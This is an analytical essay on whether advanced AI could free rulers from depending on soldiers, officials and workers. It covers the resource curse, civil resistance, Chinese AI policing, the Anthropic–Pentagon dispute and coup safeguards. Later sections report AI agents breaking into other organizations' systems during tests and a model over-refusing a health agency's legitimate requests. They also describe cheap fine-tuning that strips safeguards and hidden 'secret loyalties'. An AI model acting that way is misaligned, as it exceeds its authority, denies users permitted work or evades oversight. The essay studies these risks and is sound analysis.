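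In some places, people also did not benefit from their rulers' need for soldiers. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, compared up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The Soviet Union mobilized more than 30 million people during the Second World War without giving them a free vote. It could force soldiers to fight by placing armed units behind its own lines to stop retreats, a method that a parliamentary government would have found hard to use.

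The great powers have needed fewer soldiers since 1970, which provides a rough test of what happens when that need fades. The United States ended conscription in 1973. Its top income tax rate fell from 70 percent then to 28 percent in 1988, but nobody lost the right to vote. Inflation, new economic ideas and competition for investment also pushed taxes down, so the end of the draft may have contributed little. Still, high tax rates, which a legislature could quickly reverse, did not last, while the right to vote did because voters could use it to defend it. According to a review of *Taxing the Rich* in EuropeNow, Scheve and Stasavage doubt that such high rates will return without mass warfare.

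### Governments that live on oil

The intelligence curse argument compares AI to oil, and that comparison can be tested. If needing people's taxes has restrained rulers, autocracies that can live on oil revenue should be less likely to become democracies, especially since their rulers can use the money to buy off opponents or pay for police.

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The strongest challenge came from *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011), which argued that earlier studies had compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. A badly governed country, for example, may fail to develop other industries and so end up both autocratic and dependent on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country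 with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil prevented democracy. They judged that only eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically from them.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data. No country had produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year before 1918, and as late as 1949 only four did, so most of the two centuries of data contained hardly any information about oil. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold. They also objected to how Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 countries, because although many of these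 became somewhat more democratic, countries without much oil moved toward democracy faster.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments gaining a larger share of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies known as the Seven Sisters controlled most of the oil trade outside the West and kept most of the profit. In the 1970s, governments took over the companies' local operations or forced them to accept worse terms. Oil revenue then began to fund the state. Haber and Menaldo were therefore right about most of the period they studied but, if Andersen and Ross are correct, wrong about the later years, which are the ones relevant to rulers today.

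Oil freed rulers from taxpayers only once the rulers controlled the oil income. AI companies now hold a position closer to that of the Seven Sisters, the Western companies that once dominated the oil industry, and a government that wants to live on AI revenue would have to tax or seize it. Governments in countries without a major AI company might get very little, and would still need taxpayers for as long as their citizens had wages to tax.

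Governments with plenty of oil money have treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both later received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's ruler spent money on schools and hospitals because he feared revolt, while Equatorial Guinea's president, who had no such fear, let a small circle keep it.

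The Omani case shows that people can lose their role as taxpayers without losing all their influence. The sultan didn't need their money, but he still needed them not to rebel. He also needed soldiers, clerks and oil workers, though an oil state can recruit many of them from abroad. Oil wealth is therefore only a partial test of what advanced AI might do, because oil doesn't replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders.

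### When the police refuse

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned La Boétie's advice into almost a manual. He argued that a ruler's power comes from sources such as skills, labor, money and the ability to punish, all of which depend on people's obedience. He listed 198 methods of protest and refusal, from mock funerals to general strikes.

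Critics thought Sharp had made obedience look too much like an individual choice. Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), objected that people live inside systems such as markets and bureaucracies, which nobody can leave simply by deciding to disobey. Closer to the argument about AI, the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung pointed out that a ruler may not need the people he oppresses, especially if he wants their land and not their labor. Galtung argued that they can then influence him only through a chain of other people, each close enough to the one before to care what happens to them, that ends with somebody the ruler does need.

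The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more participants, and they did much better when soldiers or police changed sides. Chenoweth often tells of a Serbian policeman who ignored an order to shoot at demonstrators in 2000 because he knew his children were in the crowd.

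These comparisons have weaknesses. People may choose nonviolent methods when a government already looks weak, which would make the methods seem more effective than they are. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), argued that the data left out some failed campaigns and counted others as nonviolent even though their supporters had rioted. Defections can also result from a campaign's success, because officers tend to abandon a ruler they expect to fall.

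Bahrain shows the limits of mass protest. In 2011 more than 6 percent of its people joined protests against the monarchy, a far larger share than most successful revolutions attracted. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims. The security forces were mainly Sunni, many of them recruits from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan, and Saudi troops soon arrived to support them. The protesters therefore had few relatives among the men facing them. The monarchy still depended completely on armed men, but the public couldn't influence the ones it used.

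Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65 percent of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8 percent. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 1.3 percent of the population, down from 2.7 percent in the 1990s. Chenoweth also thought that campaigns relied too much on street demonstrations, which are easier to organize online than strikes but put less pressure on the government. Another reason Chenoweth gave was that governments had learned better ways to divide and watch their opponents. The decline began before governments had much AI, so AI can't be its main cause. But AI is arriving when one of the public's most important forms of leverage is already weakening.

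### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most direct evidence that AI strengthens an autocracy comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. It identified about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with companies making facial-recognition AI. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

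Local agencies bought more of this AI in the three months after unrest. Because they bought it where they expected trouble, simply comparing places with more AI to places with less wouldn't show whether it worked. The researchers instead used thunderstorms and similar weather conditions, which the police don't control but which affect whether people protest on a given day, especially when protests are happening elsewhere in the country. They then tested whether days with weather that usually favors protest saw less unrest where the police had already bought a lot of AI.

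In their main estimate, where each quantity is measured against its usual variation,

effect of favorable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × security agencies' stock of AI.

The effect of the weather is 0.92 for an agency with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, for one with a stock a standard deviation above average. When agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. AI that banks, schools and hospitals had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run or technologically advanced local governments.

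The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of nearly half. Beraja and colleagues also warn that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI. A fall in reported unrest does not show whether people have become more content or more afraid that the police will recognize them.

Most of this effect came from making existing police more effective. An officer who can identify the organizers of a protest can visit them at home before the next one, and doesn't have to face a crowd in which he might see his own relatives. AI can therefore weaken protest long before robots can do police work. But some replacement had already begun. A year after buying facial recognition, agencies were hiring fewer police, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. These figures cover only new recruits, so they don't show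 that the total number of police fell.

### How much work AI agents can do alone

Facial recognition does one part of a police officer's job. AI that replaces an engineer or a senior official has to carry out a long series of steps, detect its own mistakes and decide when it has finished.

The research group METR rates an AI agent by how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks the agent completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this figure at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The figure was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in the spring of 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Most of its tasks involve software, where agents are strongest.

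A success rate of one-half is too low for most jobs. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the agent completed tasks of nearly five hours half the time, but could manage only 27-minute tasks if it had to succeed four times out of five. Small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent has to get *n* steps right, succeeds at each with probability *p*, and nobody corrects its mistakes, then

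chance of finishing the job correctly = *p*ⁿ.

An AI agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent reliability per step, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 98 percent. Agents can often catch their own mistakes, which improves these odds. Where they don't, an employer needs people to check the work, and those people keep some leverage.

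Two tests from autumn 2025 gave very different impressions of how close agents were to replacing office workers. For *GDPval*, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to set tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals, judging blind, rated the best model's version as good as or better than the human one in almost half of cases. By December, OpenAI said a newer model had reached 71 percent. The *Remote Labor Index*, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animations and games, which took people an average of 29 hours. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would have accepted for only 2.5 percent of the projects.

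Both results are a year old, and agents have improved so much since then that the 2.5 percent is surely too low for the best systems now. The difference between the tests is more informative than either score. The professionals in *GDPval* had already decided what needed doing and supplied the necessary files, whereas a freelancer has to work out what the client wants, use several kinds of software and deliver something that fits together. Much of what employers pay for is this kind of work, which tests of separate tasks leave out.

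AI companies have the strongest reason to automate their own research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that automated their work could improve its AI faster, then use the better AI to automate more of the research. It would also have a reason to keep its best systems to itself, so outsiders might not find out how few people it still needed.

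This seems to have begun, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern," which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

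An outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), found a similar limit. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Agents seem to be better at carrying out research than at judging whether it has answered the question. With only two papers, Kirgis and colleagues could not say how often this happens.

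### Few lost jobs so far

If AI could already replace most workers, employers would presumably be doing it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found no widespread displacement of American workers in an August 2026 update of their research, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Companies may be using AI for the simple tasks they used to give beginners, or they may be correcting for having hired too many young programmers before 2022. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found essentially no change in pay or hours, but it covers only the first two years after ChatGPT appeared.

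Job losses can also lag behind AI's abilities because the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up still limit output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still had to decide what to build, test it and find people who wanted it.

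Weak effects on employment don't prove that workers have kept their leverage. An employer can refuse a pay rise by pointing to software it hasn't yet bought, if workers believe the software could do their jobs. Workers' leverage could also drop within one budget cycle, once replacing them costs less than a strike. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), a study of earlier automation, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional industrial robot per thousand American workers reduced wages by about 0.4 percent.

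### Officials and their discretion

Officials can restrain a government by delaying or refusing to carry out orders, or by applying them leniently. Computers had taken over some of that discretion before offices used language models. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how Dutch student grants and traffic fines had come to depend on software. Caseworkers had once judged individual applications, but by then the program's rules determined the decisions, and its designers held the discretion.

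Australia's Robodebt scheme showed what can happen when such a program is wrong. From 2016 the government used software to compare welfare recipients' reported incomes with an average calculated from their annual tax records. Officials had previously investigated discrepancies before demanding money, but now the government sent demands without investigating and told people to prove that they owed nothing. Because many recipients had irregular work, the averages were often wrong, and the government made unlawful claims against more than 400,000 people. It took several years, a court case and eventually a royal commission to establish this. The software, which used no advanced AI, mainly removed the employees who would have had to look at each case.

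AI has so far mostly helped officials instead of replacing them. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37 percent were using AI, usually for only one or two purposes. The British government later gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product and found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive.

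A government can also get rid of officials without replacing their work. According to the US federal government's personnel office, about 317,000 people left the government in 2025 and only 68,000 were hired. This reduction was mostly a political decision, not the result of AI taking over jobs. The cost of replacing officials depends on how much of their service the government wants to keep. A ruler who doesn't have to win elections may be willing to let pensions arrive late, and would then need fewer clerks.

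### Weapons that still need crews

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Its 2023 directive doesn't ban such weapons, but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Autonomous weapons may already have been used. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had deployed drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though the panel didn't say whether they had killed anyone that way.

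The war in Ukraine has produced better evidence. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that drones that steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually controlled drones. A human operator generally still chose the target. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position, and the soldiers in it, using only drones and ground robots, which people controlled from a distance.

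Drones let fewer soldiers do more damage, but Ukraine still needs many soldiers. It lowered the minimum conscription age in 2024 because it needed more troops, and it had about 880,000 people under arms in early 2025. Crews have to launch and repair the drones, infantry has to hold ground, and someone has to supply both with food and ammunition.

For a ruler, the ability to operate drones from a distance may matter more than full autonomy. A coup or a crackdown needs far fewer people than a war, and an operator watching a crowd on a screen may find it easier to fire on people than a soldier close enough to hear them. A few hundred loyal operators could perhaps do what once took several battalions. No government is known to have tried this against a large uprising, and drones are poorly suited to guarding a parliament for months or making a city's employees go to work.

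### Agents that disobey

A ruler who replaces people with machines because people might refuse his orders needs the machines to obey. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems without authorization during security tests. OpenAI paused some of its training and use of agents after further incidents.

These agents could act on real systems without people directing each step, but they didn't always do what their owner wanted. Their disobedience wasn't a refusal to harm anyone, as a conscientious soldier's might be, and the public gained nothing from it. A general who replaced his officers with such agents would no longer have officers who might refuse orders, but he would still have reason to worry about what his forces would do.

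AI agents do not yet obey reliably, so owners still need engineers to monitor them, investigate what went wrong and shut them down. Nobody has yet demonstrated on a large scale that AI systems can be made loyal to a single person. If companies make agents that reliably follow instructions, even for good reasons, they will also have produced one of the things that someone plotting to seize power would need.

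### Role by role

| Role | What AI does now | How far replacement has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers and AI researchers | Writes much of the code and leads some research at AI companies | Under way, with people supervising |
| Other office workers | Completes many separate tasks, but is less dependable on whole projects | Partial, and clearest among beginners |
| Officials | Drafts and summarizes, while older software makes routine decisions | Partial |
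| Police | Identifies and tracks people | Partial for surveillance, conjecture for arrests and crowd control |
| Soldiers | Guides drones and helps find targets | Partial for attacks, conjecture for an army |

AI has gone furthest in replacing workers who could never have brought down a government. Employers can increasingly do without junior programmers, for example, but a strike by them would hardly affect a ruler. Soldiers and police could threaten him immediately by refusing orders, and AI can't yet replace them.

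AI researchers have unusual leverage because they are few, hard to replace and close to the systems that someone plotting to seize power would want to control. But their companies are trying harder to automate their work than any other work, so they could lose that leverage while most other people still have jobs and most armies still consist of people.

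## What else could restrain those who control AI

A president who replaced his army with robots would still need a company to supply the AI, and the company would need researchers, chips, electricity and land for its data centers. On this view, as Berkowitz conceded about drones, automation shifts dependence to other people instead of ending it. How much influence those people have depends on what they could withhold and how easily the powerful could do without them.

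| Who | What they could withhold | Ways around them |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' staff | Research, and silence about what they see | Automated research, secrecy, dismissal |
| Chip makers and their governments | New chips and the machines that make them | Stockpiles, smuggling, factories at home |
| Towns, states and utilities | Land, water and power | Another town, a private power plant |
| AI companies | New models, and permission for particular uses | Competitors, legal compulsion |
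| AI systems | Carrying out an order | Retraining, or a model that doesn't refuse |

### Staff who object

In 2018, Google employees learned that their company was helping the US Department of Defense analyze drone footage with AI under Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract expire, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Its researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, and executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million.

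The department gave the work to other contractors, and Maven grew into one of its main AI programs. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. The protesters had changed their employer's conduct for almost seven years, but they had not kept the technology from the department.

Employees of the leading AI companies applied a different kind of pressure that July by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. It had 1,171 signers, a number that soon passed 1,200. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees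 at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both companies welcomed the letter.

None of the people who signed the 2026 letter threatened to stop working. They wanted the government to help their employers do something the employers said they favored, whereas the protesters of 2018 wanted their employer to give something up, and a few left over it. The letter is therefore a weak test of the staff's leverage. It may be useful because it shows each signer how many others share the worry. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gave that as his reason for signing.

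The signers would probably struggle to agree on a demand worth striking for. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because it let people sign without believing that the time to intervene had come.

Other employees acted more like the Google workers who protested Project Maven. In February 2026, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist to limit military use of its Gemini models, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2026). A month later, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Department of Defense.

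Automated research would make it cheaper to replace researchers who quit. It would also leave fewer people who know what a company is doing and could tell outsiders. Suppose *n* people know about a plot, and each would independently report it with probability *p*. Then

chance that somebody reports it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1,000 employees know about a plot and each has a 1 percent chance of speaking out, the plot will almost certainly become public. With 100 employees the chance of exposure is 63 percent, and with 20 it is 18 percent. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but real employees influence each other. A company can already hide a plot from most of its staff, but automation would make this much easier.

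The remaining 20 might each be very hard to replace, and 20 people can agree to refuse more easily than 1,000. But a leader could choose them for loyalty and give them a share of an enormous fortune, as La Boétie's tyrant did with his favorites.

### Chips, electricity and land

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips that AI companies use. Both would be very hard to replace. So far, governments have used this leverage mainly against other countries. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, and the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022.

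Chinese companies responded by stockpiling and smuggling chips, renting computers abroad, and buying from domestic makers such as Huawei. They still built strong models, though probably more slowly than they otherwise would have. Chips also keep working for years after delivery, so a supplier that cut off a would-be dictator would mostly limit how much computing power he could add. And a foreign company or government, over which his own citizens have no influence, would make that decision.

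Electricity is different because nobody can stockpile enough to run a large data center for long. Grid operators could shut down a data center within minutes, but a company can avoid depending on them by generating its own power. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its Memphis data center for about a year before the county issued a permit for any of them. The company maintained that temporary turbines didn't need permits.

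Residents who object to data centers have had some success. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a huge data center complex that would have used city water. The developer kept the site outside the city and switched to a cooling system that needed far less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract that December. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a data center proposal in September 2025 when the council seemed about to reject it.

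Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $64 billion in American data center projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Of that, $46 billion was delayed. A delay can be expensive for a company racing its competitors, so residents can win concessions. They have mostly asked for less noise, lower electricity bills and protection of their water, and a developer can grant these without changing what anyone does with the AI. A town that wanted a say in how the AI is used would have to persuade other towns to turn down the project and its tax revenue.

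### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can deny a government more than the company's employees can, because the company owns the models. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

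In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why the word "lawful" did not satisfy him. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The department's spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the dispute was largely about who would set the limits.

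At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he had many other vendors and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. But they were consistent as bargaining tactics, because a buyer can escape a supplier's leverage either by replacing the supplier or by forcing it to comply.

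Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department gave itself six months to find a replacement. It kept using Claude in the meantime, including in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

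Anthropic could not have prevented this. The court found that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department, it cannot see the department's requests, change the model or switch it off. The company could withhold only its future models.

Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it, and struck down one of the designations. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that ruling lets the department remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but doesn't cover the rest of the government.

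In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to take the case.

The Defense Department managed to replace Claude. In September 2026, Brandi Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly finished. On November 20, Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities."

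The government was more eager to keep working with Anthropic where it had fewer alternatives. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, began using it in April, within two months of Trump's order. In December, Anthropic opened a newer version to approved public-sector security teams, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Having a scarce product kept Anthropic working with the government, but it did not persuade the department to accept the two limits.

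### A public check or a private veto

Supporters of the government saw Anthropic's refusal as an abuse of private power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." He thinks officials who answer to the public, not companies seeking profit, should decide how to fight wars.

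Calling Anthropic's refusal a veto exaggerates the company's power. The department could buy from others, as Judge Lin noted, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. But the objection would be stronger if Anthropic had no competitors. A refusal that stopped the government would give one company's leaders control over national policy, and voters can't remove them, so a company's refusal is easiest to defend when it has little effect on what the government does.

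Amodei believed he was protecting the public from surveillance, but the public had no part in choosing the limits and could not have made him keep them. Many people rewarded Anthropic by switching to Claude, which may make other companies more willing to refuse. Even so, Anthropic was exercising private power, though for a purpose that many citizens supported. The clearest public benefit of its refusal was that it made a contract negotiation public, so courts, legislators and voters could respond.

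OpenAI made its own agreement with the department on the day Anthropic lost the department's business, and later described similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If every leading supplier insisted on such limits, the department could not avoid them by switching to another leading supplier. Emerson expected weaker parties to gain power by combining in this way. But limits that sound similar can forbid different things. A clause that forbids only illegal surveillance, for example, would not cover the data purchases that worried Amodei. OpenAI also said that companies should help inform these decisions, "not make them alone."

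### Machines that refuse

Soldiers and officials can refuse to help someone seize power illegally. If AI replaces them, developers could train it to refuse as well. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that sets out how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people have always needed to seize power illegitimately, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

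Claude has to judge what is legitimate. Its constitution directs it to ask whether people are gaining power through a process widely recognized as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them to break it, especially when the agents work for the government. They warn against "AI henchmen," which would be loyal to their owners and willing to commit crimes for them.

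An AI that follows the law avoids much of Thayer's objection, because legislators, not a company, would have written its rules. But it protects people only as well as the law does. It could analyze data the government legally buys about Americans. It could also help a president who first persuaded a compliant legislature to change the law. Claude's broader test covers more of these cases, but gives more discretion to the model and the company that trained it.

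Refusal by AI would also work differently from refusal by people. Soldiers in an army of 10,000 will disagree about an order, but 10,000 copies of one model have had the same training, so they will tend to refuse or obey together. If training them to refuse works, a ruler could face a more complete mutiny than any army has managed. But anyone who finds a way around that training could use the same method on every copy.

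Models also refuse requests they should fulfill. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Mistakes like this give customers a legitimate reason to ask for a model that refuses less, and a customer who planned to misuse the model could give the same reason.

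The Washington ruling shows how a government might treat such a model. The majority upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because the company "encodes restrictions into Claude." The judges accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. If the majority's reading stands, a defense secretary could exclude a model because it might refuse an order, without anyone first having to show that the order was proper.

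### Taking the refusal out

Whoever trains an AI system can also train it to stop refusing requests, and this can be very cheap. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and further training that cost less than 20 cents. For their own tests, developers also make versions that refuse less. OpenAI was evaluating one when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as The Decoder describes.

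Anthropic keeps the ability to retrain Claude because training can go wrong, and a model with bad values that resisted correction would be dangerous. Its constitution lets Claude decline to take part in something wrong, but not resist retraining or shutdown. If someone stole the model or bypassed the company's official decision-making, Claude should stop helping and become passive, without deceiving or sabotaging anyone. A leader who controlled the training could therefore remove the model's refusals without any resistance from it.

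Forethought recommends that AI developers write rules against helping with coups into the documents that govern their models' behavior, and have independent groups test whether the models follow those rules. It also recommends that developers check the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Under its proposals, models that do AI research would refuse to insert such loyalties or help anyone get around security. Security would also be strong enough to prevent even senior executives from accessing models without safeguards.

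Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that some are beyond any single leader's power to remove, such as oversight by a legislature or terms of use that a company enforces technically. It also argues that others will be harder to remove if they impose little burden and many people understand why they exist. Finally, it suggests that many leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity, and the safeguards could prevent one from arising.

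The Anthropic dispute weakens the reply about terms of use, because the company had no technical way to enforce its terms on a model that the department was running. A company could enforce them by running the model on its own computers and letting the government send requests, but an army would be reluctant to depend on computers it didn't control in a war. The reply about opportunity seems more convincing, because someone who has to order a retraining, obtain a restricted version and deceive the auditors takes more risks than someone whose AI already does whatever he asks.

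All of these replies rely on someone other than the leader, such as an engineer who would notice the retraining or a legislator who would object. A model trained to refuse would give those people more time and better evidence, but it would not restrain a leader who had already replaced or silenced them.

### Rights that don't depend on being needed

A vote gives people influence whether or not anyone needs their work. Retired people, for example, supply little labor, but they vote in large numbers, so governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. Audits work differently, by giving outsiders information that a company would prefer to keep private.

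In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) argues that without new safeguards, AI will make dissent irrelevant, since a system that predicts and manages people can get around their objections. His remedies include a legal right to move between AI systems, public funding for alternatives, and official bodies where users and workers could contest automated decisions. These measures would give people standing to object even if those who control AI no longer needed them, but someone would still have to make companies and governments comply.

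The main weakness of legal duties is that courts can't enforce them alone. In 1788 Alexander Hamilton wrote that courts have neither force nor will, only judgment, and rely on the executive to carry out their decisions. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling, and in 1838 federal troops expelled the Cherokee, thousands of whom died. White settlers wanted their land, not their labor, and most had no vote, so the Cherokee could neither enforce the ruling nor punish anyone for ignoring it.

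The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that rulers respect legal limits when citizens agree on what would violate them and are ready to act together against violations. Advanced AI would make such action less damaging to the ruler. However, presidents, generals and company owners also want protection from one another. Forethought suggests that even the most powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards against coups, since none of them knows who might carry one out. An agreement among them on such safeguards could preserve courts and elections without relying on the public's leverage. But it could also protect only those who are part of it, as Magna Carta mostly protected barons and other free men when King John accepted it in 1215.

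Audits would need similar support. OpenAI told California's governor in October 2026 that it backed annual independent audits and effective ways to shut its systems down. An auditor who found a secret loyalty could report it, but the report would matter only if a regulator could stop the company from using the model. Auditors may also miss secret loyalties, which Forethought expects to be very hard to detect.

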